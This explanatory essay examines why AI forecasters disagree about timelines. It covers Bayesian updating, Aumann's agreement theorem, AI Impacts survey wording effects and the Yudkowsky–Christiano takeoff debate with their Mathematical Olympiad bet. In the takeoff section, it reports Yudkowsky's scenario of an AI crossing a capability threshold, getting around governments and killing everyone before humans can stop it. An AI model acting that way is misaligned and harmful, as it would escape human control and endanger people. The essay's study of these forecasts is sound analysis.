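# Why AI developers keep disagreeing about the future, and why so little careful long-range forecasting is done

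## What AI developers disagree about and why agreement might be expected

AI developers, academics and independent forecasters try to predict when AI will surpass human experts, and what will then happen to the economy and to human control of the technology. Their predicted dates differ by years or decades, although most of them read the same papers and use the same AI systems. A person's "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some stated level. People usually quote the median, the date by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level.

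In March 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett both worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing power and AI capabilities. Barnett thought Erdil had the longest timelines of anyone there and that his own were about the shortest. They recorded a conversation to find out why, and Epoch released it on 28 March as *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* One milestone they discussed was economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years running. The US economy was then growing by a little over 2% a year. Erdil's median estimate for reaching the milestone was about 35 years, while Barnett's was 10 to 15.

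Barnett thought that he and Erdil had the same underlying model with different parameters. Both considered the coming decade the most likely time for a transformation, because the computing power used to train AI was growing faster than anyone could sustain for long. They disagreed about how many abilities AI still lacked. Barnett said AI had gained game playing, language and mathematical reasoning within about ten years, and thought that perhaps two to four abilities remained. Erdil answered that those gains had required a billionfold increase in computing, that only a little more than a thousandfold was likely before 2030, and that this might add one more ability of the same size. He doubted that it would be agency, the capacity to carry out a plan and adapt it as circumstances change, which he thought most jobs depend on. Barnett thought another crux (a question whose answer would change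 a person's view of the larger dispute) was how much training on one kind of task improves performance on others.

In *AI Timelines*, an earlier dialogue from November 2023, Erdil gave a median of 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave 4. Each of the three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

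The forecast dates have since moved closer, but they still vary widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put a 35–65% chance on AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, according to his *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026). Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the record of a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo.

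### Facts, forecasts and values

All of these disagreements are empirical, meaning they are about what is or will be the case. They differ from disagreements of value, which are about what would be good. Two people can share every forecast about automation and still disagree about whether to welcome it. Evidence can in principle settle an empirical disagreement, whereas people who want different things have to bargain or persuade each other to want something else.

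Disagreements about AI risk might really be disagreements about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for such disagreements in the long interviews of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. The study was first posted in December 2025, and the September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes. Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks on AI risk into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third model reconciled the results. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments on the same topic and identified the "root" divergences, the incompatible premises that would remain even if every other difference between the two arguments were resolved.

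On existential risk, 40% of the root divergences were causal claims, 26% were forecasts and 11% were value judgements. Claims about current facts made up 39% of the premises in these arguments but only 19% of the roots, so the two sides mostly accepted each other's account of the present. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep pace and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

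Disputes about jobs depended even more on prediction, with forecasts making up 48% of the roots of disagreement and values 7%. AI companionship was the exception, with values behind about a third of the divergences. Eugenia Kuyda, who builds companion chatbots, argues that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questions whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good she set out to measure, though he does not contest her measurements. However, Koçak and colleagues' data included few arguments on this topic, and the overrepresentation of values among the divergences was not statistically significant.

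Podcast guests are not a representative sample of AI developers, and what people say in an interview may differ from what convinced them. About three quarters of the conclusions also rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to supply. Value judgements went unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so the models may have missed some conflicts of value. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which is good evidence that the extraction worked but weaker evidence that the models did the harder job of identifying where two arguments conflict. In support of their findings, Koçak and colleagues cite a separate project in which opposing experts argued with each other for months and also traced their differences to causal models and forecasts.

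### Priors, likelihood ratios and calibration

Forecasters generally treat a probability as a degree of belief. On this view, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, "30%" describes how confident someone is, and a person can attach it to an event that will happen once or never. The probability that a person gives a claim before seeing some piece of evidence is the prior, and the revised figure is the posterior. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for revising is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

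*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose that Ann thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will automate most research within ten years, and Bob thinks there is a 50% chance. Both then see a result that is five times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. Ann's odds go from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 4.8%, and Bob's go from 1:1 to 5:1, or about 83%. The gap between their probabilities has grown from 49 percentage points to 79, although both updated correctly and in the same direction. An onlooker could easily mistake Ann's small change for stubbornness, but Bob's odds are still 99 times hers, as they were before the result.

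If more results of the same strength arrive, each independent of the others, the gap eventually closes:

| Results seen | Ann | Bob | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 49 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 83.3% | 79 |
| 2 | 20.2% | 96.2% | 76 |
| 3 | 55.8% | 99.2% | 43 |
| 4 | 86.3% | 99.8% | 14 |

This convergence depends on Ann and Bob agreeing about how strong each result is, and Erdil and Barnett did not agree. Barnett was impressed by progress on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. He recalled that within a year AI models had gone from little better than guessing to beating the graduate students hired for comparison. Erdil thought that such tests missed the abilities that matter most in ordinary work. He was influenced more by AI companies' revenue, which had grown faster than he predicted in 2023, and he had shortened his median for remote work from 40 years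 to 30. He said he would update further if models became good at Pokémon games for which they had never seen a walkthrough. People who weigh the same news so differently need not converge as more of it comes in. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) describes people who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence and grow further apart over time.

Barnett also asked whether Erdil had made any large revision towards longer timelines in the previous three years. By the usual Bayesian rules, someone's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. If every revision goes the same way, they can predict the next one and should make it now. Erdil replied that he had not revised often enough to reveal a bias, and that OpenAI's disappointing GPT-4.5 had pushed him slightly towards longer timelines. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst disputes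 the Bayesian rule, arguing that people can drift predictably apart without being irrational, though his argument requires giving up standard Bayesian assumptions.

One way to judge forecasters is by their calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Checking this takes many questions with known answers, so we cannot tell which of two forecasters was better calibrated from a single event such as the arrival of advanced AI. Well-calibrated forecasters can also disagree. Someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but will disagree on most days with a meteorologist who has looked at the radar.

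### Aumann's agreement theorem

An opinion is a kind of evidence. If Bob is sensible and gives an event a high probability, Ann should suspect that he knows something she does not. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen very different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other meet this condition when they tell each other their probabilities.

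Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Ann tosses it once and sees heads, so her probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. Bob tosses it once and sees tails, so his is 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Now suppose Ann has seen three heads in four tosses and Bob has seen one in four, and neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin. They announce the same 2/3 and 1/3 as before, but each may now suspect that the other's figure is based on a single toss and give it little weight. Aumann's result implies that they will keep revising and announcing their figures until the figures match.

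The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that Ann and Bob commonly know they are in. Ann's probability is the same number everywhere in that set, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. If she knew only that she was somewhere in the set, her probability would be an average of identical numbers, which is that same number. The same holds for Bob. Ann's and Bob's numbers are therefore both the probability of the same event, calculated from the same prior and the same information, so they must be equal.

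Cowen and Hanson (2004) point out in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that, under the theorem, when two reasonable people trade estimates, neither should be able to predict whether the other's next figure will be higher or lower than the one just stated. Barnett could predict quite safely that Erdil's next date would be later than his, so some assumption of the theorem must fail in their case.

A lack of common knowledge probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since the two men told each other their numbers in person. The condition also doesn't have to hold perfectly. Cowen and Hanson report later proofs in which it is enough for both people to know whose estimate is higher, and others in which near-certainty about each other's views produces near-agreement. The condition is less likely to hold in the wider field, partly because people give dates for different things. Barnett's median went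 from 10–15 years to 20 or more when the milestone changed from 5% growth to 30%, because he was only 70–80% sure that even fully human-level AI would produce growth that fast.

Nobody is fully rational. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Cowen and Hanson reply that biased people could also agree if some part of each person's mind treated that person's first impressions as data that need correcting, much as a chief executive discounts reports from subordinates. That seems like the right standard, but few people meet it.

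The assumption of common priors looks weakest. Erdil said that before he studied AI he might have expected 30% annual growth to be some 200 years away, while Barnett had guessed the late twenty-first century. Barnett suggested that they had started from different priors and updated in the same way ever since. In Aumann's sense, though, a prior is what a person would believe with no relevant information, and both men had already absorbed a good deal about economies and technology. Differences in that background count as information, which conversation could in theory pass on, but much of it is too diffuse to recount in practice. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, observe that disagreements often survive a thorough briefing on every relevant fact that is easy to communicate.

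### Whether differing priors are reasonable

Aumann's theorem does not require people to agree if they may start from any priors they like. Cowen and Hanson grant that the assumption about priors, unlike the theorem's other assumptions, makes a big difference. But they point out that with no limits on priors there are almost no limits on reasonable belief, which hardly anyone accepts. People readily criticise a manager who trusts his own judgement over that of better-qualified staff. Yet most of them seem to start with a similar bias in their own favour; in one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. When each side assumes, without much evidence, that it reasons better, disagreement can continue indefinitely. Cowen and Hanson call such disagreements dishonest because the disputants break a standard they apply to other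 people, usually through self-deception rather than lying.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, considers where priors come from. He imagines each person at an earlier stage, before knowing who will have which prior, and calls the beliefs held at that stage a pre-prior. His condition is that a person's actual prior should equal the pre-prior updated on who received which prior. For example, two astronomers with the same data might disagree about whether the universe is finite purely because their priors differ. To satisfy the condition, each must believe that his own prior would have been different had the odds of a finite universe been different, and that his colleague's prior has no such connection to the truth except where it happens to follow his own. If the priors came from their genes, neither can believe this, because the genes a person inherits don't depend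 on whether the universe is finite.

Erdil remarked that he might "just generally think things are slower" than Barnett does. By Hanson's argument, Erdil could keep that leaning only if he had reason to think that whatever produced it was a better guide to the future of AI than whatever produced Barnett's. Otherwise, both should move their forecasts towards a date in between.

The argument depends on the condition about pre-priors, which is open to dispute. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's paper "not clearly right" but grants that, if right, it would strongly support common priors. People have to start from some assumptions when they judge the origins of their starting points, so the demand for an unbiased origin cannot be met at every step. Hanson's case is strongest against a leaning that comes only from temperament. Erdil could defend part of his leaning by noting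 that the world economy has never grown at anything like 30% a year, but that is evidence, which Barnett can weigh too. Agreement might also have a downside. Cowen and Hanson concede that scientists with unreasonable faith in their own projects may work harder on them, and so add more to what everyone knows.

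## Surveys of AI researchers and answers that change with the wording

Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo had studied timelines at length, but few AI researchers have. Thousands answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in October 2023, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Many of the others may have had no settled forecast, in which case some of the spread in their answers comes from how the questions were asked.

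Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results.

### The sample and the two ways of asking

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found working email addresses for 18,459 people, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that opinions about AI risk would not affect who took part. In a pilot, a $50 reward raised the response rate, and AI Impacts then offered it to everyone.

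A 15% response rate could still bias the results. AI Impacts reports in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Critics have worried more that people alarmed about AI were especially likely to respond. To check, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that alarmed respondents did not produce the 5% figure, but it doesn't show whether the forecast dates are biased.

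Each respondent received a random selection of the questions. Grace and colleagues also randomly split the respondents into two halves and worded the timing questions differently for each. One half estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that the milestone would be feasible within 10 years, 20 years and, for most milestones, 50 years (40 for the others). In both forms, respondents give three points on the same curve, which shows how their probability rises over time, so someone who thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should give an answer consistent with that on either form.

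To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. A combined forecast of "50% by 2047" therefore means that the respondents' probabilities for 2047 average 50%, not that half of them chose a date before 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the published dates depend partly on the analyst's choices in both the fitting and the averaging.

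### Every task and every job

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both cover what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

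The combined forecasts reached 50% in these years:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap is hard to justify because occupations consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do all the tasks in every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, and it could arrive earlier, since many tasks people do aren't part of any job. A consistent forecaster would give full automation at least as high a probability as high-level machine intelligence by any given year. The respondents' combined forecasts put full automation decades later.

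Different people answered the two questions, so this result doesn't require any individual to have contradicted themselves. But each person was assigned a question at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. Most of the gap must therefore come from something about the questions.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. One is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Leaving out that assumption should make forecasts later, because a war or a disaster might hold up research, but the effect seems too small to explain the gap. In 2023 the combined forecast for every task was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which suggests roughly 30% by 2037. The forecast for every occupation was only 10% by 2037.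 For the missing assumption alone to explain that difference, researchers would have to see at least a two-in-three chance of a disaster derailing progress by 2037.

The other difference is what came before the question. People who forecast full automation had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. This difference probably matters more, because anyone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will find it easier to think of obstacles. If so, the later date might be the more carefully considered one. Or the exercise might have focused people on one difficult job and made them too pessimistic about automating the others. Testing these explanations would require asking both groups the same preliminary questions.

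Comparisons between years are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts had added four new publication venues to its sample by then, but respondents from the original two held similar views to the rest, so researchers do seem to have changed their minds. AI Impacts chose the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which gives the results of its 2024 survey.

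### One milestone, two dates

Comparing the two forms is a cleaner test because the description of the milestone stays the same. In 2023, people who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The fixed-years form also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference was not an accident of one sample.

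Grace and colleagues also used a third method, asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same average rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years from the direct question about every task but far from the 93 years for every occupation.

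Answers about extinction were steadier but showed a similar inconsistency. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a comparable disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second estimate should be lower than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause such an outcome.

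### How much of the spread is disagreement

A wide combined forecast does not show that researchers disagree, because they may all share the same uncertainty. Suppose the average of everyone's forecasts gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving in 2070. The average would look like this if every researcher gave each date a 50% chance, in which case they would all agree. It would look the same if half of them were certain of 2030 and the other half were certain of 2070, in which case they would disagree completely.

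If we measure spread by the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), the two contributions add up exactly:

*variance of the combined forecast = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean dates*

Only the last term reflects disagreement. Individual researchers were also quite uncertain. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes from high-level machine intelligence. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The forecasts of an "optimist" and a "pessimist" in this survey may therefore overlap a great deal.

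Researchers also differed widely when the wording was the same. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers gave estimates from 0% to 100% for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with a first degree from North America, a pattern that random error would not produce three times.

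Noise from wording is easy to mistake for disagreement, because both widen the spread of answers. Suppose every researcher would say 17 years on one form and 34 on the other. Pooling the forms, as Grace and colleagues do for their main results, would make the group look divided by 17 years even though its members all thought alike. Randomly assigning the forms reveals this kind of noise, since the wording shifts one whole group's answers relative to the other's, but it doesn't reveal the noise in a single person's answer. Someone who picks 2040 today might have picked 2060 last week, and the only way to find out is to ask the same person again.

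A larger sample does not help to separate these sources. The 2023 survey had a narrower confidence interval around its combined forecast than the 2022 survey, but Grace and colleagues explain that this came from having more respondents, which made the estimate of the average more precise. Individual researchers' forecasts had not moved closer together.

### Unformed views or faulty questions

The simplest explanation for the effects of wording is that most respondents had not thought much about the long run and made up an answer on the spot. Someone who had already worked out a timeline should give consistent answers whether asked for a year or a probability. Contradictory answers also support this explanation. Of the 2,752 people whose timing answers Grace and colleagues processed, 206 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, even though the probability that a milestone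 has been reached by a given year cannot be lower for a later year. Some of them may have misread the form.

Thinking more about the subject does not seem to change the typical answer about risk much. AI Impacts found that people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction probabilities similar to everyone else's, or somewhat higher. They might still be less sensitive to wording. One could test this by checking whether the gap between the 17-year and 34-year answers is smaller among people who had thought hard about timing.

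The other explanation is that the problem lies in the questions. A careful reader could take "every task" to mean ordinary human work, and "every occupation" to include rare jobs that nobody would bother to automate, even though the instructions said to ignore adoption. AI Impacts tried to catch such misunderstandings by having people explain their reasoning aloud as they took a trial version of the survey. That makes gross confusion less likely, but people can understand a definition and still think of different examples when they apply it.

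An experiment outside the survey shows how much the wording of a question can change the answers of people who have no firm opinion. Grace and colleagues report that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two versions of a question. The lower estimates came from people who had seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and who answered in the form "1 in X". The AI researchers' 5% could therefore reflect a belief that the chance is tiny. AI Impacts doubts this, because someone who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5.

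Unformed views and faulty questions probably both contribute, since wording most influences people who don't already have an answer. The doubling from 17 to 34 years is better evidence for unformed views, because both groups read the same description of the milestone. The 69-year gap may be due more to the questions, which differed in their assumptions and in what came before them. Barnett's dates also changed when the milestone did, but he could explain why.

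More careful thought would therefore make the survey's answers more consistent, but it might not bring them closer together. Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo had thought about timelines for far longer than nearly all respondents, and they still disagreed by decades.

### Expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting

Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents were "AI experts, not forecasting experts". Researchers know how the technology works and have watched it improve, so they are well placed to judge what current methods might do next. Forecasting when every job will be automated also requires judging things outside their field, such as how much companies will spend on computing. Expressing these judgments as a probability is a further skill, which includes checking that answers to related questions are consistent. Specialists in many subjects have forecast poorly, and publishing machine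 learning papers gives researchers little practice at forecasting.

Averaging can make up for some of this. If some people guess too early and others too late, their errors partly cancel, and the average of many poor forecasts can be quite accurate. Grace and colleagues leave open how far this applies to their survey. Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If a question pushes most people towards later dates, the average will be later too, however many people answer. AI Impacts recommends treating the results as rough estimates and as a reason for more dedicated analysis. It also defends asking, arguing that policymakers already act on guesses about the future of AI, usually unstated, and that the answers disproved a common claim that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk.

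## The Yudkowsky–Christiano debate and its bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Hasty answers may explain some of the disagreement among surveyed researchers, but they don't explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed, since the two had argued for years about how AI would come to surpass people. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano led work at OpenAI on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and now heads the Alignment Research Center. In September 2021 they spent several days in an online chat with Ajeya Cotra and others, looking for a prediction about the next few years on which they differed. MIRI (2021) published the first transcript on 22 November.

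Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this argument back to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, who expected AI to transform the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution had.

### Continuous growth or a sudden jump

The dispute is about "takeoff", when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected takeoff to be continuous, though fast by ordinary standards. In a 2018 essay he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so on his theory people would see AI transform the economy before it became powerful enough to escape their control.

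Christiano argued that when a technology is worth a lot of money, many people work on it and soon find the easy improvements, so a small team can leap ahead only in a neglected field. He expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars in AI by the time it could automate research, which would leave few big surprises to find. He thought an AI that could improve itself to superintelligence in a day would come years after one that needed a month. He imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research in a year, doubling it again in six months, and again in three. This progress is smooth, but if each doubling takes half as long as the last, they all fit within two years, so the usual name for his view, "slow takeoff", is misleading.

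Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI crossed some threshold and killed everyone. His main evidence was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution selected our ancestors for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, yet people with the same brains later built nuclear plants. He inferred that a small change in design can bring a wide range of abilities at once.

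He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. That number can rise smoothly past 1 and still change the result abruptly. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, an average of 0.999 leaves about 7 after 5,000 generations, while an average of 1.001 gives about 148,000.

Yudkowsky thought that even a gradual improvement in AI might not show up in the economy, because regulation and bureaucracy hold back so much of it. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would make little difference. By the time an AI was clever enough to get around governments and have an enormous effect, he thought, it would be too late to stop it.

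Cotra helped Yudkowsky and Christiano pin down their disagreement. They agreed that an AI able to reach superintelligence in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. Christiano thought the slower AI would come years earlier. Yudkowsky saw no reason to be sure of that, and if the gap were shorter than two years, the faster AI would reach superintelligence first.

### Two readings of the same history

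Each man thought the previous six years supported his view. Yudkowsky pointed to DeepMind's Go programs, which overtook the best human players within a few years. Christiano replied that Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year from 1980 to 2015. He first estimated that AlphaZero, the strongest of DeepMind's programs, was five or six years ahead of that trend, then raised the figure to about ten after further checking. He kept his theory because he expected jumps in neglected fields, and few people had put much effort into Go before DeepMind did. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit with hindsight, to make the past look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph he relied on dated from 2014.

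They also drew different lessons from the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Yudkowsky stressed that earlier machines did not fly at all, even slowly. Cotra, explaining Christiano's position, replied that the first flight did little for travel until people had spent decades improving aircraft. On that view, AI's equivalent of the first flight had already happened in 2012 with AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current wave of AI. Yudkowsky thought it was still to come, and no further fact about aeroplanes could have settled which comparison was right.

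The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was harder for Christiano to explain. He looked up the original 2017 paper and found that the design had cut the computing needed for translation by a factor of 10 for one pair of languages and 100 for another, which he admitted surprised him. He expected such gains to shrink as the field grew, and said it would be very strong evidence against his view if teams of 10 or 20 people made hundredfold improvements shortly before transformative AI. Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size.

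This was finally a real disagreement about the near future. Christiano said it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind matched Google's best translation system the next year with a tenth of the computing. But companies rarely publish the figures needed to check such a claim, and both men thought a new method might first succeed at a task nobody had been measuring.

### The search for a bet

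Christiano wanted to bet partly because Yudkowsky kept saying that events surprised people like him. He argued that anyone who says this should be able to name some of the surprises in advance. A bet forces both sides to do so and stops them from reinterpreting the outcome afterwards.

Yudkowsky and Christiano's first ideas for a bet failed because Yudkowsky could not win in time to collect. Christiano suggested betting that the world economy would grow by 10% in a year before any catastrophe, a bet Yudkowsky could lose in any year but win only when the world ended. Yudkowsky named events that would make him think Christiano was right, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model, or ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year. Christiano later replied that he did not expect either event.

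Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, seemed a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano guessed that its revenue would start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if revenue stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two, so he could offer only to bet on "literally anything else but that". Cotra proposed a basket of AI benchmarks and a bet on how many would break upward from their trends. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work. He imagined them both looking at the same graph and himself protesting, "No that is MY trend, you don't get to follow it", because he also expected most benchmark trends to continue in the short run.

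Yudkowsky and Christiano came closer to a bet on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, but did not make one. Christiano saw a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought the proof was more likely to come first, mainly because he doubted that such growth would ever happen.

These failures suggest that even careful forecasters can keep disagreeing when their theories make the same near-term predictions. Ann and Bob, the imaginary forecasters from earlier, converged because each result they saw was five times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. If two theories give the same probabilities to everything that happens in the next five years, every likelihood ratio is 1, and five years of news will leave their supporters as far apart as before. Yudkowsky and Christiano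 expected their theories to diverge clearly only near the end. Yudkowsky said there would be "some tiny utility" in Christiano's conceding six months before it, and Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months.

### The terms of the Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. After MIRI published the first transcript, a reader mentioned that the forecast on the site Metaculus was about an 8% chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 under the rules of the "IMO Grand Challenge", a proposed test for AI. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano, relying on memories of the contest from 2008, said 4%.

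Christiano then looked through ten past contests. He could imagine a machine winning gold in two of them, thought it possible but difficult in four, and thought it unlikely in the rest. In some years a gold medal required only four full solutions, fewer than he had remembered. He raised his estimate for a gold medal to 8% and gave a 4% chance that a machine would solve the hardest problem.

Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold" in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. He recorded the odds as "Paul at <8%, Eliezer at >16%" and later took Yudkowsky's figure to be exactly 16%. The winner would receive "epistemic credit", with no mention of money. Christiano also invited Yudkowsky to bet on the hardest problem, which he defined as usually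 the sixth, with exceptions based on the problems' subjects, but Yudkowsky did not take a side.

Yudkowsky originally predicted "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", and he rejected the Grand Challenge's requirement that developers release the AI as open source before the contest.

### July 2025

In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google system that writes formal proofs, solved four of the six problems, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. That was enough for a silver medal, but Christiano had said that silver would earn neither man credit. In July 2025 OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that their language models had solved five problems, for 35 points, exactly the cut-off for gold that year. Neither solved the sixth, a combinatorics problem about placing rectangular tiles on a 2025-by-2025 grid. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won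 the bet.

The winner depended on the wording of the bet. Christiano would have won a bet on the hardest problem, which by his definition was the sixth. He would also have won if they had kept the open-source requirement, or if both models had failed on one more problem.

Christiano had anticipated other disputes and, earlier in 2025, posted detailed rules on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the prediction market Manifold. Developers had to finish the system before 15 July, could not adjust it after seeing the problems, and could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also noticed that he and Yudkowsky had used different deadlines, and said he would have given about 10% if developers had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems. The difference did not matter, because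 both companies announced their results within days of the contest.

### How far a two-to-one result should move anyone

Yudkowsky had given an AI gold a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so the likelihood ratio was 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. An observer who began undecided, with odds of 1:1, should move to 2:1, or from 50% to 67% confidence that Yudkowsky was right. Someone who began at 10% would move only to 18%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% ÷ 84%, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the undecided observer would have moved to 52% confidence in Christiano.

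Christiano counted the evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit and Christiano about an eighth of a bit. If Yudkowsky's true chance of winning was 16%, he would gain one bit 16% of the time and lose about 0.13 bits the other 84%, for an average gain of 0.05 bits. Moving an undecided observer to 95% confidence takes about 4.2 bits, or typically some 85 independent bets like this one.

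A bet in which one person says 75% and the other says 25% gives about 0.8 bits of evidence on average if either is right, and five or six such bets would achieve the same result. One reader urged Yudkowsky and Christiano to find a question on which their probabilities fell on opposite sides of 50%. Yudkowsky replied that it would be extremely difficult to find anything within five years that he thought 75% likely and Christiano thought 25% likely. Christiano also wanted more bets, but the Olympiad bet was the only one they agreed on.

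### A test of the theories or a guess about mathematics

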